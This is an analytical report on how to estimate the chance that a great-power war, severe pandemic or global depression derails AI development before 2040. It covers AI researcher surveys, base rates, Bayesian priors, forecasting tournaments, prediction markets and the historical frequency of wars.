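# The chance that war, pandemic or depression interrupts AI development before 2040

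## What has to be estimated, and why AI forecasts often leave it out

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every task that people now do for pay. Governments, companies and researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare. Forecasters make them by polling the people who build AI, extending measured trends, or pooling predictions from the public. AI development depends on chip factories, electricity, very large investments and skilled staff, and a big enough war, pandemic or economic collapse could cut off any of these. Many published forecasts leave that possibility out, either because forecasters were explicitly told to ignore it or because the forecasts don't mention it. Anyone who wants to plan around such a forecast therefore has to estimate the chance that one of these events interrupts AI development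 before 2040.

### The condition in the surveys

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 1,714 AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." On that assumption, their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

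The wording is at least a decade older than that. Müller and Bostrom used the same phrase when they polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They set a lower bar, machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040. Bostrom used a similar condition in 2011, when he and Anders Sandberg asked 35 conference participants for dates "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The questions that Müller and Bostrom reprint from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College are about the earliest date and include no such condition.

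Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 clause excludes only a global catastrophe that halts progress, while the later one excludes any "major negative disruption" and leaves respondents to decide what counts as major. One researcher might include a deep recession or a government ban on large training runs, while another might include only the collapse of civilization. A world war or a repeat of the 1918 influenza would surely qualify, but a regional war might not, so nobody can say exactly which futures the 2047 date excludes.

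AI Impacts published its newest survey round in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The report defines the term but mentions no assumption about disruption. The assumption very probably still applies, because the survey's director writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has used "almost entirely identical questions every year", apart from small edits and additions. This is an inference from past practice, and checking the 2026 wording would settle it.

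People often drop conditions of this kind when they repeat a forecast. The abstract of the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* keeps the condition "If science continues undisrupted", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 2047 date in a sentence without it.

It is reasonable to ask AI researchers about the technology alone and to estimate the chance of wars and pandemics separately. Grace and colleagues note that they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's course, and a specialist in neural networks has no special knowledge of the risk of war in the Taiwan Strait. Readers go wrong if they treat the researchers' answers as a complete forecast, because those answers leave out the chance of an interruption.

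### Does the survey contain its own estimate of disruption?

The 2023 survey also asked a separate group of 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every human *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. This question carried no instruction about disruption. Grace and colleagues report much later dates for it than for the first question, with a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap between the 50 percent dates could be the respondents' own allowance for catastrophe, and Grace and colleagues name expected disruption as one conceivable cause.

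A rough calculation makes it hard to believe that disruption is the main one. A straight line between the two published points for tasks (10 percent in 2027, 50 percent in 2047) gives about 30 percent in 2037. The occupation question gave 10 percent for that year. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, then

30% × (1 − chance of derailment) = 10%,

and the chance of derailment would be about 67 percent. The respondents would have had to think it twice as likely as not that some disaster would derail AI within fourteen years. The straight line is only a stand-in for the survey's actual curve, but a better curve would not rescue a figure like that.

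Other differences between the questions probably explain more of the gap between the task and occupation dates. The occupation respondents first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have pictured robots where the task respondents pictured software. Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of interruption. It still matters because only the task dates have the condition attached, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that they have circulated far more widely than the occupation dates.

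### Forecasts with no stated condition

A forecast that extends a past trend leaves out disruption automatically, even if it never states that assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The same passage compares the systems of 2023, which managed tasks of a few seconds, with today's, which finish research tasks that take experts hours to days. No world war, 1918-scale pandemic or global depression occurred in those years, so the trend can't show how one would affect AI progress.

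Personal forecasts often leave out such interruptions too. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Its reasons why this might come later include a technical wall, a shortage of computing power and the chance that the writer is "fundamentally wrong about everything". It does not list war, pandemic or depression, although the chance of being wrong about everything is broad enough to include them.

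Other forecasts should already include the risk. Metaculus is a website where members of the public predict the answers to dated questions. A question such as "When will this system be announced?" covers delays caused by war unless its detailed terms exclude them. A careful forecaster who fears a war over Taiwan will already have moved some probability to later years, so a further discount would count the same war twice. Most forecasters may not be that careful, however. Model-based forecasts, such as those of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, may include a term for interruptions or an adjustment that the forecasters made by hand after running the model. If a forecast has neither, its published date assumes no interruptions.

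### The two factors

The quantity to estimate is a product:

**chance of derailment = chance that the event occurs × chance that it derails AI development once it has occurred**

The chance that an event derails AI development is P(D) = P(E) × P(D | E), where E is the event, D is a derailment caused by it, and the bar means "given that". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this formula for depressions. It multiplies a chance of about 10 percent that a depression occurs in 20 years by a 50 percent chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, which gives 5 percent.

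The chance that an event would derail AI development if it happened deserves as much attention as the chance that it happens, though people who worry about a particular danger usually argue about the latter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a regional war somewhere in the world has an 80 percent chance of breaking out before 2040, and that such a war has a 2 percent chance of derailing AI development. Its contribution is 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6 percent. If a world war has only a 6 percent chance of occurring but would derail AI development half the time, its contribution is 0.06 × 0.50 = 3 percent. That is nearly twice as much, although the world war is about one-thirteenth as likely.

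The product also limits how much each danger can contribute. If the chance of a world war is 6 percent, its contribution can't exceed 6 percent, however badly it would damage chip factories. The regional war would contribute only 2 percent even if it were certain, so a better estimate of its likelihood is hardly worth the effort, but a better estimate of its effects could change the result severalfold.

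### The events and the period

All chances "before 2040" cover the 13 years from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2039. The report considers four kinds of event, with a second, much higher threshold for nuclear weapons.

| Event | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the strongest states, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | Proxy wars; clashes like the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969 |
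| Nuclear use | The detonation of at least one nuclear weapon as an act of war or attack | Tests and threats |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear use that kills at least 10 million people | Attacks on the scale of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Severe pandemic | A pandemic that kills at least 1 percent of the world's people, now about 80 million | COVID-19 |
| Global depression | A fall of at least 10 percent in world output per person from peak to trough | The recessions of 2009 and 2020 |

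These events overlap, so the total is not simply the sum of the separate products. A nuclear catastrophe would most likely come during a great-power war, and either could cause a depression.

### Halt, delay and derailment

The second factor depends on what "stopping AI" means, and the phrase is used in three ways. A *halt* is a period of five years or more without improvement at the world's technological frontier. If one country falls back while others continue, the halt is local. A *delay* means that a given capability arrives later than it would have without the event, whether or not progress stopped. A *derailment* is a delay long enough to push the capability past the forecast date.

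If a war damages chip production, a capability that would have arrived in 2034 might arrive in 2037 instead. Progress slows but never stops, so this is a three-year delay without a halt. The war makes a forecast of "by the end of 2035" wrong, but a forecast of "by the end of 2039" still comes true. The later forecast can survive even a long halt. If a pandemic stops all progress from 2028 to 2034, a capability that was due in 2031 might still arrive in 2037.

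The same event can be likely to derail one forecast and unlikely to derail another. Much depends on the slack, which is the time between when the capability would otherwise arrive and the deadline. A capability due in 2038 has less than two years of slack, and a fairly mild shock could use that up. Timing also matters, because a war in 2038 cannot derail something that arrived in 2034. If a forecast has an early expected date, only the risk before that date counts.

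Historians can look for halts directly, because a halt would show up as five years without improvement in a record of the best available engines or computers. Delays are harder to establish, because nobody can observe when an invention would have come without the war, and a war can also bring some inventions forward.

### Base rates and where to draw the line

Estimates of the first factor usually start with a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened per year over a stated period of history. To calculate it, a forecaster has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases that count as the same kind of event as the one in the forecast. This choice can matter more than the arithmetic that follows.

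The base rate for pandemics depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. From 1901 to 2025 the world had five pandemics, four of influenza (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and COVID-19, which gives a base rate of 4 percent a year. If only pandemics that killed at least 1 percent of the world's people count, the rate drops to one in 125 years, or 0.8 percent a year. Only the 1918 influenza plausibly reached that threshold, since COVID-19 killed less than half a percent even on high estimates. Leaving HIV off the longer list is also a judgment. It has killed more than 40 million people, but over more than four decades, so a forecaster interested in sudden shocks might well exclude it.

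A stricter threshold leaves only one case from the past century, which makes the base rate unreliable. One more such pandemic would have doubled it, and one fewer would have brought it to zero. A looser threshold adds cases, but most of them are poor models for a pandemic severe enough to interrupt AI development. The 2009 influenza pandemic provides evidence about how often new viruses spread around the world, but almost none about what 80 million deaths would do to a research laboratory.

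The same holds for war, a word that covers both a border clash with a few dozen dead and a conflict that kills tens of millions. Lowering the threshold for what counts as a war raises the first factor, since small wars are more common, and lowers the second, since small wars rarely disturb technology outside the area of fighting. The two changes partly cancel, provided that both factors refer to the same class of war. The serious mistake is to take the likelihood from one class and the effect from another. In the invented example, the two wars contributed 1.6 and 3 percent, or 4.6 percent together, ignoring overlap. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of a regional war by the 50 percent effect of a world war would give 40 percent, almost nine times as much.

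## Turning a yearly rate or a dated forecast into a chance before 2040

A base rate gives a frequency per year, and published forecasts of wars and pandemics tend to end in 2030, 2050 or 2100. We have to convert both into chances for the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 before multiplying them by the chance of derailment. The arithmetic is simple, but we need judgment when there is at most one historical case, or when the historical record and the forecasters disagree.

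### From one year to thirteen

If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the world gets through one year without it with chance 1 − p, and through h years in a row with chance (1 − p)^h. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)^h**

A 2 percent chance each year becomes 1 − 0.98^13 = 23.1 percent over 13 years. Multiplying 2 by 13 gives 26 percent, which is too high because it counts a future with two such events twice. The error is small for rare events, but at 10 percent a year multiplying gives 130 percent, while the correct figure is 74.6 percent. Over 13 years, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent becomes 1.3 percent, 0.5 percent becomes 6.3 percent, 1 percent becomes 12.2 percent, and 5 percent becomes 48.7 percent.

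Historical records usually yield a rate, written λ, which is the average number of events per year. If events strike independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one in h years is

**1 − exp(−λh)**

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. A rate of 0.02 a year gives 22.9 percent over 13 years, so for rare events it hardly matters which of the two formulas a reader uses.

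### When history holds few cases or none

Dividing the number of events by the number of years is unreliable when there have been no events. A century without a disaster would give a yearly rate of zero and a 13-year chance of zero, yet a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.5 percent would fail to occur in a given century about 61 percent of the time. A century without a disaster is consistent with many different rates, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one.

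That decision is called a *prior*. It gives each possible rate a weight, based on how plausible the rate seems before looking at the record. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of the rates that make the actual record more likely and lowers the others. The forecast is the average of the chances these rates imply, using the new weights.

The oldest recipe of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial and, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession* states the assumption, takes all values of the yearly chance to be equally likely at the outset. After n quiet years, the chance of an event in the next year is then 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another quiet year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year does pass quietly, the chance for the following one is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of these fractions almost everything cancels, which leaves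 the chance of no event in the next m years:

**(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)**

After 100 quiet years, the chance of 13 more is 101/114, or 88.6 percent, so the chance of an event is 11.4 percent.

The rule is flawed because its answer depends on how the same period is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows this with two invented seismologists who have both seen ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of ten more quiet years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They started from different priors without noticing. Before any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

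Laplace's rule also tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes this to the 50 percent chance the rule gives to the event happening in the first time step. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the flat prior, under which a chance between 0 and 0.0001 is as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases, so very small chances should get more weight.

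Working with a rate per unit of time, instead of a chance per trial, removes the dependence on years or decades. Sevilla and Erdil first try a prior proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same whatever unit of time a forecaster picks. With no past events, however, it leads to the absurd answer that the event will certainly not happen. They repair this by adding one imaginary event to the count. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, is proportional to 1/√λ and needs no repair. After k events in T years, Bayes' rule turns it into a curve proportional to λ^(k−1/2) × exp(−λT). Averaging exp(−λh), the chance of a quiet h years, over that curve gives the chance of no event in the next h years:

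**(T/(T + h))^(k + 1/2)**

Sevilla and Erdil's recommended formula is the same except that the exponent is k + 1, so it always gives a higher chance of an event. This table shows the chance of at least one event in the next 13 years, based on a 100-year record, using each formula and the plain average rate.

| Events in 100 years | Plain average rate | Jeffreys prior | Laplace in continuous time (k + 1) |
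|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 72.3% | 73.9% |

With ten past events, the methods agree to within two percentage points. With none, the Laplace figure is almost twice the Jeffreys figure, and the record can't be used to decide which is better because both methods start from the same record. When the count is near zero, most of the answer comes from the prior. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event, which barely changes the estimate when there are ten real events but largely determines it when there are none.

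Forecasters sometimes use the "rule of three" for events that have not happened during the period on record. After n years without the event, a yearly rate above 3/n is hard to believe, since it would have left less than a 5 percent chance of going that long without one. For a century without the event, that means at most 3 percent a year, or about 32 percent over 13 years. This is an upper limit, and using it as a best estimate would greatly overstate the risk.

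If a forecaster starts the record at the first known event because nobody knows how good the earlier records are, Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that event out of the count, since a record chosen to start with an event is certain to contain one.

### Converting a forecast with another end date

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that some event happens between 1 January 2027 and the start of 2050, a period of 23 years. The constant yearly rate that would produce this figure, the implied hazard, follows from running the earlier formula backwards:

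λ = −ln(1 − 0.20)/23 = 0.0097, or just under 1 percent a year

Over 13 years that rate gives 1 − exp(−0.0097 × 13) = 11.8 percent, or about 12 percent. Both steps fit in one formula, where P is the published chance and L the length of its period in years:

**chance before 2040 = 1 − (1 − P)^(13/L)**

L must be measured from the start of the forecast period. If the forecaster had given the same 20 percent at the start of 2023, L would be 27 years and the result 10.2 percent. The start date matters for the many forecasts made in 2022, because several of the years they cover have already passed.

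### When the hazard is not constant

All of this spreads the danger evenly, and in three situations that is misleading.

One is a danger concentrated in the next few years. Suppose the same forecaster gives 20 percent by the start of 2050 and 10 percent by the start of 2030. Half of the danger falls in the first three years, at a rate of about 3.5 percent a year, and the rate then drops to about 0.6 percent. The chance of getting through to 2030 is 0.90, and ten of the remaining twenty years fall before 2040, so the chance before 2040 is 1 − 0.90 × (0.80/0.90)^(10/20) = 15.1 percent instead of 11.8. When a forecast has two end dates, both are worth using. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants disagreed about the timing of the risk from nuclear weapons. Some spread it evenly over time, and others thought the period up to the end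 of 2024 was unusually dangerous.

A hazard may also follow a trend. If it starts at 1 percent in 2027 and grows by a twentieth every year, the thirteen yearly hazards add up to 0.177, and the chance before 2040 is 1 − exp(−0.177) = 16.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for a flat 1 percent hazard. For any other path, the sum of the yearly hazards likewise replaces λh.

Finally, clustering inflates the count. If the ten events in the last row of the table came in two bursts of five, each set off by a single cause, there are only two independent cases. With k = 2, the Jeffreys formula gives a 26 percent chance of a new burst in 13 years, compared with 72 percent for k = 10. The tournament's participants faced this problem with the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which some counted as one event and others as two. If one event makes another more likely, and the first has just happened,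 the long-run average will instead be too low.

### What scoring has found about forecasters

The tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), is the largest attempt so far to get careful forecasts of disasters of this kind. It ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

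*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made their forecasts. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time for prizes to matter, so the organizers also paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains.

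The median expert ended with a forecast of a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster ended with 9 percent. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Four months of debate barely moved either group, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and easier to explain if they were looking for support for what they already thought.

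It would help to know which group is more accurate, but superforecasters and experts working in their own fields have scored almost the same so far. That comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among the participants.

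Individual participants failed to beat two very crude methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this happened partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Progress in AI was the clear exception. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

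Accuracy on these questions also had no measurable connection with views about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was about as worried about the year 2100 as the least accurate quarter. The scoring therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low figures to the experts' high ones, and any calculation based on the XPT should be done separately with each.

### Why nobody has a track record here

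The superforecasters earned their title in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the tournament's questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent. A question about a world war before 2040 covers a longer period, and a reasonable answer to it lies outside that range.

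Someone who makes a forecast in 2026 about the end of 2039 must wait until 2040 to check it, and will then have the result of only one event. Metaculus has asked forecasters to predict values 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years from 2022, so its ten-year forecasts cannot be checked until 2032. Metaculus warns that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

Scoring such forecasts early creates its own bias. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulates a forecaster who knows the exact chance of 100,000 events happening by various dates. Scoring these forecasts before all the dates have passed makes them look too low. The early results contain too many hits because an event counts as soon as it happens, while a "no" becomes final only at the deadline.

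Rare events are also a poor test of skill. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the outcome of every rare-event question perfectly, but does no better than a coin flip on the others, scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events, who is moderately good at the even-odds questions, gets a better score of about 0.10.

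Testing forecasts of rare events such as world wars also requires more cases than history will supply. Even 100 unrelated cases can be too few. Suppose 100 unrelated dangers each have a true chance of 2 percent, and one forecaster says 2 percent for all of them while another says 1 percent. There is about a 40 percent chance that at most one event will happen, in which case the second forecaster will get the better Brier score despite being wrong by half.

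The answer can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public, people who gave the chance of human extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave figures about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a comment under the XPT's announcement. The format probably affects skilled forecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less when the results came out.

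### Market prices for unlikely events

A prediction market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents suggests a 5 percent chance. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and prices are fairly good estimates for likely events, but they tend to be too high for unlikely ones, a long-known pattern that betting researchers call the favorite–longshot bias.

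Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed American market, up to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. At that rate of loss, and ignoring fees, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2 times in 100. Kalshi's prices also move in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a 1-in-1,000 event can't have a correct price there. The market is thin, with the median contract attracting only $8,982 in total from both sides.

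The size of the bias is much less certain than its direction. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket, a larger market. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost 19 percent of what they spent. The loss shrinks to 6 percent if every question counts equally, and becomes a 4 percent gain if related questions are first grouped by event. The pattern appeared in political contracts but not in sports contracts. It probably has several causes, including a taste for long odds and misjudged probabilities, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns against assuming any one of them without evidence from the market in question. There is therefore no standard correction for a low price.

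The market price for an event before 2040 can also stay wrong because correcting it doesn't pay. Suppose the true chance is 2 percent and the contract trades at 5 cents. A trader can buy the opposite side for 95 cents and will almost certainly collect $1, an expected return of 3.2 percent. A savings account at 4 percent would earn more in one year, and the trader may have to wait thirteen. If the market pays no interest on stakes, a trader who wants 4 percent a year would bet against the event only if the contract cost more than about 41 cents, and would bet on it only below about 1 cent. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to correct the error. Page and Clemen, whose work Bürgi and colleagues summarize, found this kind of distortion on an earlier market, InTrade, in contracts far from their closing date. For catastrophes, prices may also be pushed down, because a winning bet on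 nuclear war could be hard to collect.

A price below about 5 cents on a long-dated contract is therefore weak evidence. It suggests that traders think the event is unlikely, but we can't use it to tell a 0.5 percent chance from a 4 percent chance. Leaving such markets out loses little information. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared a market with polls of forecasters working in teams and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Small groups of proven forecasters beat larger crowds in both the market and the polls.

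### Pooling several forecasts

Different forecasters will give different numbers, which need to be converted to the same event and the same 13 years before they are pooled. Three pooling methods are common.

The median is the middle forecast, and the mean is the ordinary average. To find the geometric mean of odds, you convert each chance P to odds, P/(1 − P), multiply the odds, take the nth root for n forecasts, and convert the result O back to a chance with O/(1 + O). Here are all three for an invented set of five forecasts, before and after changing one of them.

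| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 4%, 10%, 40% | 4% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Highest changed from 40% to 80% | 4% | 19.4% | 7.6% |
| Lowest changed from 1% to 0.001% | 4% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried forecaster, who contributes 8 of its 11.4 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny numbers, and a single forecast of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others forecast. This is a weakness for rare events, where people write 0.001 percent without considering whether they mean 0.1 percent. The median leaves out both extremes, even if the forecaster at one end knows something useful.

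The choice of method barely matters for forecasts near the middle of the scale: all three pool 30, 40 and 50 percent to about 40. This limits how much we can learn from past tournaments about pooling small chances. In the XPT's scored questions, taking the median improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that in the earlier tournament, the Good Judgment Project's best pooling method beat the simple average of a control group by 60 percent. The control group worked alone and without training, so some of that gain came from better forecasters. Pooling clearly helps, but these results don't show which method is best at 2 percent.

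The median is the sensible default, partly because the XPT's organizers publish group medians, and nobody can recover a mean from those. Where individual forecasts are available, the mean is also worth showing. If five forecasters hold conflicting views of the world and each is equally likely to be right, the mean of their forecasts is the correct chance. A wide gap between the mean and the median is also a sign that a minority sees a much greater danger.

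### Setting forecasts against the historical record

Averaging the historical figure with forecasts counts the record twice, because most forecasters have already used it. Forecasters commonly start from a base rate and then adjust it, as XPT participants did where they could agree on one.

It is better to start from the historical record and ask what the forecasters know that isn't in it. Individual XPT participants did poorly against a forecast of "no change", which is some support for starting there, although that forecast was bound to do well on rare events that hadn't happened yet. A war under way, a new weapon or a change in how states behave is a good reason to move away from the historical figure, and a stronger one than a general feeling that times are dangerous.

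Suppose one event in 100 years gives a 17 percent chance by the Jeffreys formula, and a converted forecast gives 12 percent. In relative terms, these differ by less than the estimates two reasonable priors would give after a century with no events, so 12 to 17 percent is a fair range. If the forecasters instead gave 2 percent, their estimate would deserve consideration if they could name what had made the event so much rarer, but without such a reason they probably just picked a small number.

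## Great-power war before 2040

Before the twentieth century, great powers fought each other about twice a century on average, according to the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019). He based that average partly on Jack Levy's 1983 list of wars. 80,000 Hours' overview *Great power conflict* applies the same average to the past 500 years. Two wars a century implies a 2 percent chance of war each year, or 23 percent before 2040. The Jeffreys formula gives 24 percent, because the choice of prior makes little difference with about ten wars to count.

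The choice of which wars to count matters more. An average of two a century must use a stricter definition of great-power war than 1,000 battle deaths. The Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, Prussia's wars with Austria in 1866 and with France in 1870–71, and the two world wars all passed that threshold between 1816 and 1945. Six wars in 130 years is a rate of 4.6 percent a year, which gives a 46 percent chance of at least one war over 13 years.

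Neither rate fits easily with the period since the Second World War. At 2 percent a year, the chance of no great-power war from 1946 to the end of 2026 was 19 percent, and at 4.6 percent it was only 2 percent. Neither calculation counts the Korean War as a great-power war, though American and Chinese troops fought each other directly in it. Researchers have argued for decades about whether the absence of great-power war since 1945 was luck or a lasting change, and the estimate for 2040 depends heavily on the answer.

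### The case for luck

According to the *constant-risk hypothesis*, the risk of a large war has not changed over time. The idea goes back to the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the wars of 1820 to 1945. He argued that wars break out at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, so most are small and a few are enormous.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, the standard one in the field. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked random. The sizes also fitted a power law, at least for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. Under that law, a tenfold increase in deaths makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer. If wars follow these patterns, long calm periods happen by chance and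 look like trends.

Clauset then asked how unusual the postwar calm was. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a drop, he kept the real starting years, gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times. About 62 percent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

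The 62 percent is the chance that such a stretch occurs anywhere in the 181 years. At the average rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, a 64-year period picked in advance would have five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The 62 percent figure applies if we singled out the years after 1940 only because they were quiet. If we already had a reason to expect a change around then, the 15 percent figure applies, and the invention of nuclear weapons is a fairly good reason.

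The postwar record is also too short to show whether the risk of war has fallen. Clauset calculates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. Great-power wars are rarer than wars in general. By the rule of three, a rate of 2 percent a year can be rejected at 95 percent confidence only after 150 years without such a war, or in about 2095 if the count starts in 1945.

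The data also leave out many early states. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War project counts a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of a certain rank with both Britain and France. Just 23 countries qualified in 1816, and all of them except the United States and Turkey were European. A rival dataset with looser criteria counts 135. The data for the early decades therefore mostly cover Europe, which was unusually calm after the Napoleonic Wars, while the later data cover the whole world. If the missing states fought often, war has declined more than the data show. The early list leaves out most of Asia and Africa, which is hard to reconcile with Clauset's view that the coverage is comprehensive from 1823.

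The gap distorts a count of great-power wars less, because the dataset includes nearly all of the strongest states of 1816. The starting date may matter more, because it excludes the Napoleonic Wars.

### How large such a war could become

War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare wars are far deadlier than the rest. A great-power war could kill 5,000 people or 50 million, and the effects on AI development would be very different. 80,000 Hours reports that the median war in the Correlates of War list killed 8,000 people in battle, while the mean was 334,000. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for about half of the total.

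Assuming constant risk, Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance of a war at least that deadly in a century, which converts to 7 percent before 2040. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied conflicts from the past 2,000 years and found no trend in the time between very large ones. They concluded that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the record probably misses the worst cases.

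These models draw each war's size at random, regardless of who is fighting. In Clauset's simulation, a border war between two small states is as likely to kill 17 million soldiers as a war between the United States and China. A great-power war must therefore be more likely to become enormous than the models suggest for wars in general, although fear of nuclear weapons may reduce that chance.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) used data on fighting intensity within the civil and interstate wars of 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars become large by escalating. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they are very large, but wars between states carry a persistent risk of growing further. A naval clash that kills 2,000 people could therefore end there or grow into a far deadlier war, and the death toll in the first month would be a poor guide to the final toll.

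### The case for a lasting change

The rival view, the *durable-peace hypothesis*, is that something after 1945 made war between great powers much less likely. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is the best-known case for a long decline in violence, and the historian Azar Gat has argued similarly. Their supporters cite nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions as causes.

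Trade and democracy can't do much to reduce the risk of great-power war. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving two countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a deadly dispute by 32 percent. That would lower a 2 percent yearly chance of war to about 1.4 percent, leaving a 16 percent chance of war before 2040. Trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Democracies have almost never fought each other, but the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy, and Russia and China aren't democracies now.

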